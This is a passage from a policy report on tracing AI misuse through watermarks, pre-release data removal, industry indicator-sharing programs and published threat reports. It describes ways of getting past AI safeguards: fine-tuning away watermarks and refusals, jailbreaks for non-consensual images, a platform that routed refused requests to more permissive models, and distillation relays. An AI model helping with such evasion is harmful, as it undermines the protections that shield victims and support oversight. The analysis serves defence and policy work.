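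Security agencies see some of the results. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

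The NCSC didn't say how many attacks there were or how many used open models. Its wording covers both private copies of a model and resold access to hosted models, which leave very different records. The agency's investigators work with the organizations under attack, and the intruder's actions may be visible on those organizations' systems even if the model isn't.

A company can detect and block an intruder without knowing whether Kimi, Qwen or Claude generated the commands. The NCSC says the current hacking tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Martin has no comparable protection, because a private conversation with Elena doesn't trigger security alerts.

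### Putting the watermark in the weights

Developers can try to make a watermark part of the model itself. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues fine-tuned an image model's decoder, the part that turns the model's internal numbers into a picture, so that every picture it produced contained a hidden signature. A user could no longer remove the mark by deleting a line of code from the surrounding software.

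But someone with the weights can fine-tune the decoder again. Hu, Jiang and colleagues did so in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), and the model then produced unwatermarked pictures with little loss of quality. A user may also be able to replace the decoder with an unmarked one from a related model.

Text watermarks have the same weakness. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu, Li and colleagues trained models to produce watermarked text without special software. The models lost this ability when fine-tuned on normal text. Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download open models, so ordinary users could remove the watermark without trying.

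A watermark in the weights would still appear in the output of people who use a model exactly as they downloaded it, which may include many scammers. But it would identify only the model, not the person using it, because every copy of the file contains the same signature unless the developer gives each recipient a different version. That becomes impractical once people can share the file freely.

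### Duties for sites and hosts

*Deepfakes on Demand* argues that Hugging Face and Civitai should clarify their rules and enforce them more actively. It also suggests giving regulators the power to act against people who create or use models to make non-consensual images of identifiable people. This could discourage casual users, who tend to find such models on mainstream sites.

Removing a model page doesn't remove the copies. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A site could compare the hashes of new uploads with those of banned files, but this would catch only identical copies.

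California's Assembly Bill 853, as the legislature passed it in 2025, extends the state's transparency rules to sites that offer generative AI systems for download. Starting January 1, 2027, these sites may not knowingly provide systems that leave out the required hidden disclosures. The word "knowingly" protects a site that can't test every upload, but it also gives the site little reason to look closely. The rule doesn't help much if a user downloads a compliant model and then removes the disclosure.

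Companies that run open models for customers can require accounts, keep logs for a limited time and block known malicious prompts, just as a closed model's developer can. PROMPTSTEAL depended on such a service. Strict rules for hosts would push some attackers to their own hardware, but others couldn't afford the computers that large models need.

### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can also try to make the model less useful to attackers before it publishes the weights. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears about attacks by increasingly autonomous AI.

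Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. To measure the effect, it compared two versions of the model on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the test. The new training would have raised that score by 57.2 percentage points without the cuts, and raised it by 47.7 with them, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. An attacker who wanted a more capable model could use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

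The effect may have been small partly because K3.1 Pro was built on K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's skills. Removing material at that stage wouldn't erase what K3 had already learned. General coding practice probably also helps with hacking, since finding a flaw requires understanding how the program works.

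The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that this approach can't work, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. He compares it to teaching doctors how to treat poisoning without teaching them how to poison. Moonshot's figures partly support him. The cuts reduced the score, but a model that stays good at programming will remain fairly good at exploiting programs.

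The argument is weaker for sexual images, because a developer can leave explicit pictures out of an image model's training data without making the model less useful for defense. But an adapter can teach the model what its developer left out, and Civitai's users readily make such adapters.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but Kimi K3 shows that this may achieve little. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the two government institutes ran after K3 launched on July 16. At the time, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model helped with exploit development and attacks, and that its safeguards blocked neither. Even if K3 had refused, users could have fine-tuned it to stop refusing, as the makers of uncensored models do.

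Testing before the weights come out is still worthwhile, because the developer can delay the release or change the model. The two institutes had at most 11 days between K3's launch and the planned publication of its weights. That is very little time to find a serious problem, agree on a remedy and retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter active, and ran the official weights on another company's servers without a filter. Outsiders normally can't test a closed model without its filter, so they have a harder time telling whether its safety comes from the model or the filter. The two setups also differed in whether K3 used step-by-step reasoning, so the filter alone can't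 explain every difference between the results.

Researchers who trace misuse need open models too. Ko and colleagues built ATLAS from an open-weight Qwen model, and SpCon needs access to an image generator's autoencoder. If every developer kept its weights secret, there would be less untraceable use, but outsiders would have fewer ways to trace the rest.

Privacy is another strong reason to run a model locally. A therapist can summarize notes without sending a patient's secrets to an AI company. A journalist in Mali could search leaked documents without leaving prompts that the government might demand from a provider. Moonshot's customers lacked this protection when the company secretly forwarded their requests to Claude. The same privacy protects Elena's operator, because a developer that kept a way to inspect his copy of the model could also inspect the therapist's.

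Companies that sell closed models also have a commercial interest in making open ones look dangerous. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, objects to what it describes as a story told by a few leading labs, in which open models enable cyberattacks and the labs' own guarded models defend against them. The objection has some force, because Anthropic's and Google's own reports describe many attackers who used Claude and Gemini. But the companies could write those reports because they had logs to search, and nobody has the records needed to write one about an open model running on private hardware.

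## Sharing leads with other developers, platforms and governments

Even when hosted models leave records, one company rarely has all of them. Elena's operator might write her messages with one company's chatbot, make her portrait with another's image tool and meet Martin on a third company's dating site. The first company has the prompts, the second has the original picture, and the third has a record of how many other people Elena contacted. If one company closes the operator's account, he can still use the other two.

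People running influence campaigns already combine services from different companies. OpenAI found that a user who praised Russia in articles for African readers had asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit a picture that Gemini appeared to have made, and the picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. OpenAI could see the editing request, Google may have had the original prompt, and Meta had the records of who ran the page.

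### A Chinese campaign seen from several sides

The ChatGPT user behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, was linked to Chinese law enforcement and asked the model to polish status reports. These reports also described wider "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government in many countries. According to one report, 300 people worked on the operations in the user's province alone. According to another, teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both open-weight models.

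| Who | What they could see | What they probably couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The plan, the status reports and the user's claims about staff and tactics | Who controlled the accounts that posted |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing, if the teams ran the models on their own computers | Any prompts or outputs |
| X, YouTube and other platforms | Posts, login records and complaints about other users | The plan that connected activity on different sites |
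| Outside researchers | Public posts and the dates when accounts opened | Deleted posts and private messages |
| The campaign's targets | The abuse they received | Who had ordered it |

OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtag and found few posts, most with no engagement. None of the YouTube videos it found had more than four views. But the user had reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so much of the evidence may have disappeared before OpenAI looked. The platforms could have checked that figure against their own records.

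One X account helped connect this campaign to older ones. In November 2025, it posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January attacking the Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports described harassment of both. X could have investigated further by checking whether other accounts used the same phone number or device.

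The user also claimed that operators had provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI saw that X had restricted Hui's account, but it couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. X should have had a record of any such complaints, but without the user's description of the plan, it might have taken them for a genuine reaction to Hui's behavior. OpenAI and X each had information that could have helped the other interpret what it saw.

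### What an indicator contains

To share a lead, a company can usually send just the indicators instead of its logs, leaving out most of the conversation around them. If the chatbot's developer found Elena's operator, it might prepare the following list.

| In the developer's records | What it could send | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fake trading site's address | The full address | It points to the scam without identifying a victim |
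| Elena's portrait | A perceptual hash | Others can look for copies without receiving the picture |
| The operator's email address and phone number | Both, if the law allows | He may have used them to open other accounts |
| The VPN's network address | The address with exact times, or nothing | Many unrelated people may share it |
| Martin's name and messages | Nothing | Other companies don't need them to find the operator |

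The developer should also say what kind of abuse it found, when the abuse happened and how sure it is of the finding. The date matters because an address that hosted a scam in March may belong to someone else by December.

Companies can use each other's hashes only if they compute them in the same way. The *Annual transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation, describes a project to make different video hashes compatible. The project hashed 435,000 known abuse videos in 2025 so that companies with different systems could find copies of them.

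A company that receives an indicator searches its own records for a match, then has to work out what the match means. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes an example from Lantern, the group's program for sharing indicators. Meta shared a link to a file on the storage service MEGA. MEGA's staff opened the file, confirmed that it contained child sexual abuse material, disabled the link and closed four associated accounts. They then found more accounts and sent the details back through Lantern.

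AI developers can also both receive and share leads in scam cases. After following up WhatsApp's lead about the Cambodian network, OpenAI sent indicators to industry partners and authorities. OpenAI doesn't name those partners or describe what they did with the information, so outsiders can't tell whether sharing it stopped any of the scams.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. The chatbot's developer would be engaging in information sharing if it sent WhatsApp the address of Elena's trading site. This sharing is normally voluntary and can happen before anyone has lost money. WhatsApp can also send information back.

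Incident reporting means formally telling an authority about an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage, such as by closing the operator's accounts and stopping him from opening new ones. A report to a government office wouldn't do this by itself, because someone would still have to tell the dating site before it could remove Elena's profile.

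The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable for early suspicions, which often turn out to be wrong, but less convincing as a reason to keep serious cases from regulators. The Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report those cases.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

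In March 2025, all of the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. As of May 2026, the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it
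- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their monitoring or testing their models. This restriction is meant to stop a company from using a rival's warning to build a better product.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, states that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The report is good evidence that the agreement works as a way to exchange information. It is weak evidence of how much harm the sharing prevents,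 because it doesn't give the number of items shared or describe any misuse that was stopped as a result.

Most of the abuse that reaches people like Martin fits these categories poorly.

| Case | Would it fit the agreement? |
|---|---|
| A scammer writes messages through an ordinary account | Probably not, because he hasn't bypassed a safeguard or gained unauthorized access |
| A scammer clones a voice with a commercial tool | Probably not, and specialist voice companies such as ElevenLabs aren't members |
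| Someone uses a jailbreak to make a sexual image of a real person | The jailbreak fits, but details of the offender and victim may not |
| A scammer reaches a model with a stolen API key | Possibly, as unauthorized access |

The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the specialists who work on a risk get information they can use. This makes sense for biological weapons, because specialists in that field have little use for information about fake dating profiles. The Forum has also shared information less formally, by helping notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports, which cover scams as well as influence campaigns. Members therefore already have contacts who could pass on a scam lead, even if the agreement doesn't cover it.

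AI developers have also cooperated against a commercial threat. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to distill their models.

Investigating distillation can involve much the same evidence as investigating a scam. Moonshot's relay to Claude depended on fraudulent accounts, and a scam network that rotates accounts leaves similar traces. If rival developers can share details of distillation networks, they could probably share details of scam networks too. But developers lose business to distillation, while victims bear most of the losses from a romance scam.

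### Lantern and child sexual exploitation

Lantern is the most developed channel for these other harms, although it covers only child sexual exploitation and abuse. Companies upload indicators, which Lantern calls "signals", to a database that Meta hosts. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled. They shared 983,602 signals that year. More than half were web addresses and more than a third were hashes. Keywords and prompts for generative AI made up 32,729, and only 6,941 were account details.

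The benefit of sharing leads is clearest in cases that span different types of business. After a police request, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be arranging payments. The payments company Block used Meta's information to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. Tech Coalition staff report that Block would have struggled to recognize the payments as abuse without that information. Microsoft also acted against several Xbox accounts, and police made multiple arrests.

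The overall results are harder to interpret. Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, beyond those the original senders had closed. That was less than a third of the 102,082 given for 2024 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though companies shared more signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition warns that companies track results differently and that some don't report them. It also says that signals about accounts have declined and that some signals concern old activity that recipients have already dealt with. The nearly one million signals may therefore be less useful than the total suggests.

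AI accounts for a small but growing part of Lantern. Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related content in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses from social media companies, and the most common type linked to services that digitally undress people in photographs. A developer could use such a link to check whether the service was one of its API customers.

Some companies that develop AI models, including Meta and Microsoft, take part in Lantern. Adobe had enrolled but wasn't yet contributing regularly. OpenAI has a seat on the Tech Coalition's board, and Stability AI and NVIDIA joined the coalition in 2025, but members don't have to join Lantern. For 2026, the coalition planned to recruit more companies that offer AI products and set up a group for them to work out which signals to share.

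### NCMEC and StopNCII

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives companies' reports through its CyberTipline, reviews them and sends them to police. OpenAI's reports can include the material itself and information about the user and the child. That is far more than a company would normally put in an indicator, because police need evidence that can identify people.

OpenAI sent 75,027 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. That is a 79-fold increase, while the pieces of content covered by the reports rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in the year to August 2025, so user growth explains only part of either increase. The figures don't show how much abuse material people tried to make with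 OpenAI's tools, because the company reports uploads as well as requests to the model and may report the same user or item more than once.

Reports about AI-generated material need extra information, because police may otherwise spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist. A Tech Coalition working group that included AI companies wrote a template with fields for the prompts, the outputs and any sign that someone had shared the material on other platforms. It wrote a second template for material produced when a company's own staff test a model's safeguards, so that police don't mistake a tester for a suspect.

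To use StopNCII, an adult selects the intimate image on their own phone or computer, and software on the device turns it into a hash. StopNCII shares only the hash with participating companies, which can use it to look for matching uploads. Microsoft, for example, has used StopNCII's hashes to keep such images out of Bing search results.

StopNCII protects privacy well, but the victim must have a copy of the image. A hash of that image also won't match a new fake made from a different photograph, or stop a person from uploading an ordinary holiday picture to an undressing tool. StopNCII can limit the spread of one fake without helping a developer find the account that made it.

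### The Global Signal Exchange and scams

Elena's case fits best in the Global Signal Exchange, which collects indicators of scams and other online fraud. Google, Oxford Information Labs Research and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance founded it in 2024. By July 2025 it held more than 320 million signals from 32 data providers, according to Identity Week's *Microsoft and Meta join the Global Signal Exchange*. The providers include Spamhaus, which lists sources of spam and malware. The total is far larger than Lantern's, but it doesn't show how many signals a person has checked or how many scams the signals helped to stop.

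The exchange holds network and web addresses, which could include the address of Elena's trading site. In September 2026, it announced a partnership to combine these addresses with information about phone numbers (Somos, *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams*, 2026). This could help investigators connect the site with the number Elena used to message Martin.

In March 2026, eleven companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026). *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the dating company Match Group among the signatories, but not Anthropic. Apple and TikTok didn't sign either, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

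The accord is voluntary and mentions the exchange as one example of a place where companies can share "best practices and other information". That is a weaker commitment than The Next Web describes, in which signatories feed information into the exchange and draw from it. A company could keep its promise under the accord by presenting general trends at a conference, which wouldn't help anyone find Elena's operator.

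OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in December 2025, according to GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* (2025), but membership doesn't mean that it contributes to the exchange. OpenAI also supported Scam.org, a public reporting site. Grant's *Global Scam Reporting Platform Launches with OpenAI Support* (March 2026) covers the site's launch. Scam.org has since joined the exchange, so Martin's daughter could report the trading site on Scam.org without knowing which company's chatbot the scammer used.

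| Channel | Main purpose | What companies send or receive | AI developers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe risks from advanced models | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Its six members |
| Lantern | Child sexual exploitation | Web addresses, hashes, prompts, account details | Meta and Microsoft, among others |
| NCMEC's CyberTipline | Child sexual exploitation | Reports that NCMEC passes to police | OpenAI, among many other companies |
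| StopNCII | Intimate images of adults | Hashes from the person pictured | Microsoft, among others |
| Global Signal Exchange | Scams and online fraud | Web and network addresses | Google, Microsoft and Meta, among others |

None of these channels is designed mainly for political influence campaigns. If OpenAI wants to tell X about the complaints against Hui Bo, it has to contact X directly or publish what it found.

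### Legal and commercial obstacles

Privacy law can restrict what companies share, because the information may identify someone. A Lantern signal can include a person's name, date of birth, gender or contact details, according to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*. Lantern therefore requires each signal to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and to fit the sender's privacy policy. These rules are easier to apply to confirmed child abuse than to someone known only to have sent affectionate messages under a false name.

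AI companies are direct rivals, so they worry that sharing information could break competition law. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, explains that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. That exception could matter for evidence of distillation, which might include large amounts of data about how customers use a model. The address of a fake trading site reveals almost nothing about a company's prices, so antitrust law is a much weaker reason not to share it.

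FDD wants the two agencies to update their advice, and it wants Congress to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover cooperation between AI companies. Either step would make it easier for lawyers to approve requests they now refuse out of caution.

Companies also fear lawsuits from people they wrongly accuse. The accord's signatories ask governments for "Good Samaritan" protection, which would shield a company that acted in good faith to stop a scam. Without it, a developer might not share a useful lead. But a company that can't be sued for careless accusations has less reason to check them, so protection should apply only if the company has reviewed the evidence and offered a way to appeal.

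Sharing can also reveal a developer's weaknesses. If a developer tells its rivals that scammers have opened thousands of accounts, it also reveals that its sign-up checks failed. The Next Web points out that such a disclosure could damage a company's reputation.

Even an agreement that allows broad sharing doesn't provide information from companies that haven't joined. Moonshot, Alibaba and ElevenLabs aren't members of the Frontier Model Forum, and neither are most of the companies that run open models for customers. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership and is exploring how to share with governments.

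The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader channel, a center led by the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies could share information about threats with one another and with officials. In February 2026, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for establishing it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) also argues for an AI threat fusion center. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). More channels could reach more companies, but a small dating site lacks the staff to monitor several databases, and a sender may not know which channel to use.

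Sharing leads with governments can help because police can arrest a scammer and seize his computer, which no developer can do. But it also carries a risk. The Chinese campaign appears to have been run by law enforcement, and an official could ask for the same kind of data to find a dissident. Lantern doesn't admit governments. Three of its participants reported receiving requests for Lantern information in 2024 to the Tech Coalition, whose policy is to reject such requests whenever it can.

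### When a shared indicator is wrong

A mistake at one company can spread through a sharing program. Suppose Elena's portrait is a stolen photograph of a real woman, and the developer shares its hash as a sign of fraud. A dating site that searches for the hash may find the woman's own profile. This is a realistic danger, because the scammers in OpenAI's scam-recovery case posed as lawyers using pictures they had apparently taken from social media. They also impersonated real lawyers, whose names could end up on a shared list.

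Technical indicators can also mislead. Account details may identify the owner of a stolen API key rather than the person misusing it, and thousands of unrelated people may share a VPN address.

Some people will deliberately supply false evidence. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement suggested that operators had supported some complaints with AI-generated screenshots. The user also quoted an official as saying that operators had forged documents from a US county court and shown them to a social media platform to get a dissident's material removed. The attempt apparently stopped partway. If a platform believed such evidence and shared the dissident's details as those of an abuser, the dissident could lose accounts on services the operators had never contacted.

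Lantern's main safeguard is to require two reviews. A person must check the signal before the sender uploads it, and each recipient must find a violation of its own rules before acting, so a signal doesn't trigger an automatic ban.

Review reduces the number of wrongful bans but doesn't prevent all of them. Suppose the woman in the stolen photograph has accounts with ten companies, and each company's reviewer has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the mistake. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all ten notice it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so she has about a 65% chance of losing at least one account. Without any review, she would lose all ten. The reviewers may not be independent, however, because someone who trusts the sender may look less closely.

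A recipient also needs enough information to check the claim. The chatbot developer can tell from an account's prompts whether the user was running a scam, while a bank may see only payments. The Tech Coalition found it difficult to give financial institutions enough context to investigate. Sending more of the conversation would make a wrongful ban less likely but would also expose more of what Martin wrote. One solution is to send only the indicator at first, then send supporting evidence to a company that finds a match.

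Companies also need a way to correct mistaken signals. Lantern lets companies withdraw their own signals, and they withdrew 44,210 in 2025. Some had probably just reached the end of their retention period, so the figure isn't a count of errors. Withdrawing a signal doesn't reopen an account that another company has already closed. The sender would have to tell every recipient about the error, and each would have to check whether it had acted on the signal. The woman could appeal to the dating site, but she might never learn that the accusation had come from an AI developer she had never used.

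## What published threat reports show and how much they miss

Most of what companies tell one another about misuse stays private, so outsiders depend on the threat-intelligence reports that a few developers publish. These reports include details that victims and journalists couldn't have supplied, because they come from the prompts themselves. But the developers choose which cases to include, so the reports can't show how common a particular scam is.

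### Who publishes, and how often

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then none until September 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) was the company's third collection of cases in a year. After another collection in February 2026, OpenAI switched to shorter reports on one or two operations each, publishing one in June, two in August and one in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered the first August report, which was about the Cambodian scam network.

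Counting web pages would exaggerate how much OpenAI has published, because it also republishes single cases as separate pages. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for example, first appeared as a case study in the October 2025 collection.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports since early 2025 | Three collections and a report on a single espionage campaign (November 2025), plus separate studies | Four collections and four shorter reports | At least two, in November 2025 and May 2026 |
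| Which cases | The "most notable and novel" misuse of Claude | Misuse of its own services, with no stated rule for choosing cases in February 2026 | Misuse of Gemini, and attacks that used other companies' models |
| What a case contains | Who the users were, what they asked for, how far they got | Actor, behavior, content and impact | The malware or hacking group, and what the AI did |
| Searchable details | Lists for many cases, including domains and network addresses | No separate list in February 2026, though the text names some sites and hashtags | Malware names and technical details |

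Other large developers publish much less. Meta has reported on influence networks it removed from Facebook, and in 2023 it posted a downloadable file of indicators for one of them. Those reports cover its social networks rather than its Llama models. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear to have no comparable series of case reports, although all run hosted models. Most of what the public knows about abuse of Grok comes from lawsuits, reporters and outside researchers. A company that publishes nothing may therefore look safer than one that describes 44 cases.

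The newest of these reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), shows why the logs matter. It describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research organization called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and who did much of the published research themselves. An outsider who tested the center's articles for AI writing might therefore have found little, even though the operators had used ChatGPT to help run the campaign.

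### What started each investigation

Anthropic's September report covers 44 cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table sorts these cases, and the seven in OpenAI's February 2026 report, by what each company says led its staff to the activity.

Each numbered group or biology case study counts as one case, and two AI labs that share a heading count as two. A case has a stated start only if the company explains how it found the activity. "We detected" or "we identified" isn't enough, because the company could have detected the activity after a tip. References to a classifier or "internal detections" count as internal detection, and references to internal or ongoing investigations have their own column.

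| Cases | Internal detection | Internal or continuing investigation | Partner or public source | Not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Conventional weapons | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Biology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Cyber operations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Scams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
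| **All Anthropic cases** | **3** | **9** | **2** | **30** | **44** |
| **OpenAI, February 2026** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **6** | **7** |

Both of Anthropic's outside leads concerned influence operations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about the radio campaign in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on the lead that exposed the political tweets in Kenya. OpenAI credits Meta with the lead for its own case about pro-Russian articles in African media.

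The share of Anthropic's 44 cases that began with an outside tip could be anywhere from 5% to 73%, depending on how many of the 30 unexplained cases did. The column for investigations is also ambiguous, because something must have prompted each investigation, and it could have been a tip. Anthropic says it conducted "an internal investigation" in the Kenyan case too, and without the mention of OpenAI's tip, that case would seem to have begun inside the company.

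The gaps probably result partly from editorial choices. Anthropic promises in its section on influence operations that each case will explain how staff found the activity, and all nine do. It makes no such promise in the sections on surveillance or cyber operations, and none of the 16 cases there includes an explanation. Some omissions may protect a source or a detection method, but saying only that a partner reported the activity would reveal little.

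### What the chosen cases can show

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse", so counting the cases of each kind doesn't show how common that kind is. Only one of Anthropic's 44 cases is about scams, compared with two of the seven in OpenAI's February report. An ordinary romance scam may be too familiar for a report on novel threats, however many people it hurts, so this difference doesn't mean that scammers prefer ChatGPT.

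A single case can still establish that something happens, though not how often. Two cases, for example, are good evidence that blocking a request can send it to another model. The developers of the platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude added a feature that sent biology questions to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a question Claude normally refuses reached Claude anyway. In the other case, staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

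Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, but this doesn't show that AI-written propaganda generally fails. Anthropic points out that it often sees an operation while people are still building it, and may stop it before it finds an audience. The sample also leaves out campaigns that Anthropic never noticed, including those that used another company's model to write their posts.

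One Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring frequency. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have helped someone make a weapon. This figure is more informative than five selected case studies because it covers a fixed period and a defined group of users. It would be more informative still if Anthropic had said how many users it searched and how many of the efforts worried it.

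### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts banned for cyber misuse in that period. Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, which left out accounts Anthropic knew little about.

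Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Someone who built working malware therefore gets a substantial score even if investigators can't find a victim. The scores measure how concerning a case is rather than the chance that an attack will succeed.

Preparation was much more common than live intrusion. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help developing attack tools, and only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

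The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, better detection alone could produce the whole increase.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
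| Higher-risk attackers | 400 | 400 |
| Higher-risk attackers caught | 100 (25%) | 256 (64%) |
| Lower-risk attackers | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Lower-risk attackers caught | 200 (12.5%) | 200 (12.5%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

Nothing about the attackers changes in this example. The company just gets better at catching the dangerous ones.

Guru and colleagues offer some further evidence of a real shift. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a network became more common, while requests for help developing tools became less common. This fits their explanation, but a company that had become better at spotting live intrusions would see the same pattern. More thorough investigations could also raise the scores, since an investigator who finds a victim can add points for harm that would otherwise go unrecorded.

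They also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The figures they give for this are shares of the accounts they studied, and a share can rise while the number of accounts falls. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people, since the operator of the fake news program in Bangladesh had 29 accounts.

Later comparisons will be harder because Anthropic has used the study to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk users. If the share of high-risk accounts rises again next year, some of that increase will come from the update.

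### Counts made without the developers

People outside the AI companies count misuse too, but they have to decide whether AI was involved without seeing the prompts.

| Source | What it counts | How it decides that AI was involved | What would happen to Elena's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Events, mostly from news stories | A reporter or editor connects the harm with an AI system | Missing, unless Martin talks to a reporter |
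| Police and consumer-fraud complaints | Complaints | The victim mentions AI, or an investigator finds evidence of it | Recorded as romance or investment fraud |
| Victim surveys | People who answer | The respondent says so | Counted as AI only if Martin suspects it |
| Studies of spam | Messages | A detector flags them, and researchers allow for false alarms | Missing, because the chat was private |
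| Interviews with scam workers | Workers and their methods | The workers describe their tools | Possibly included |

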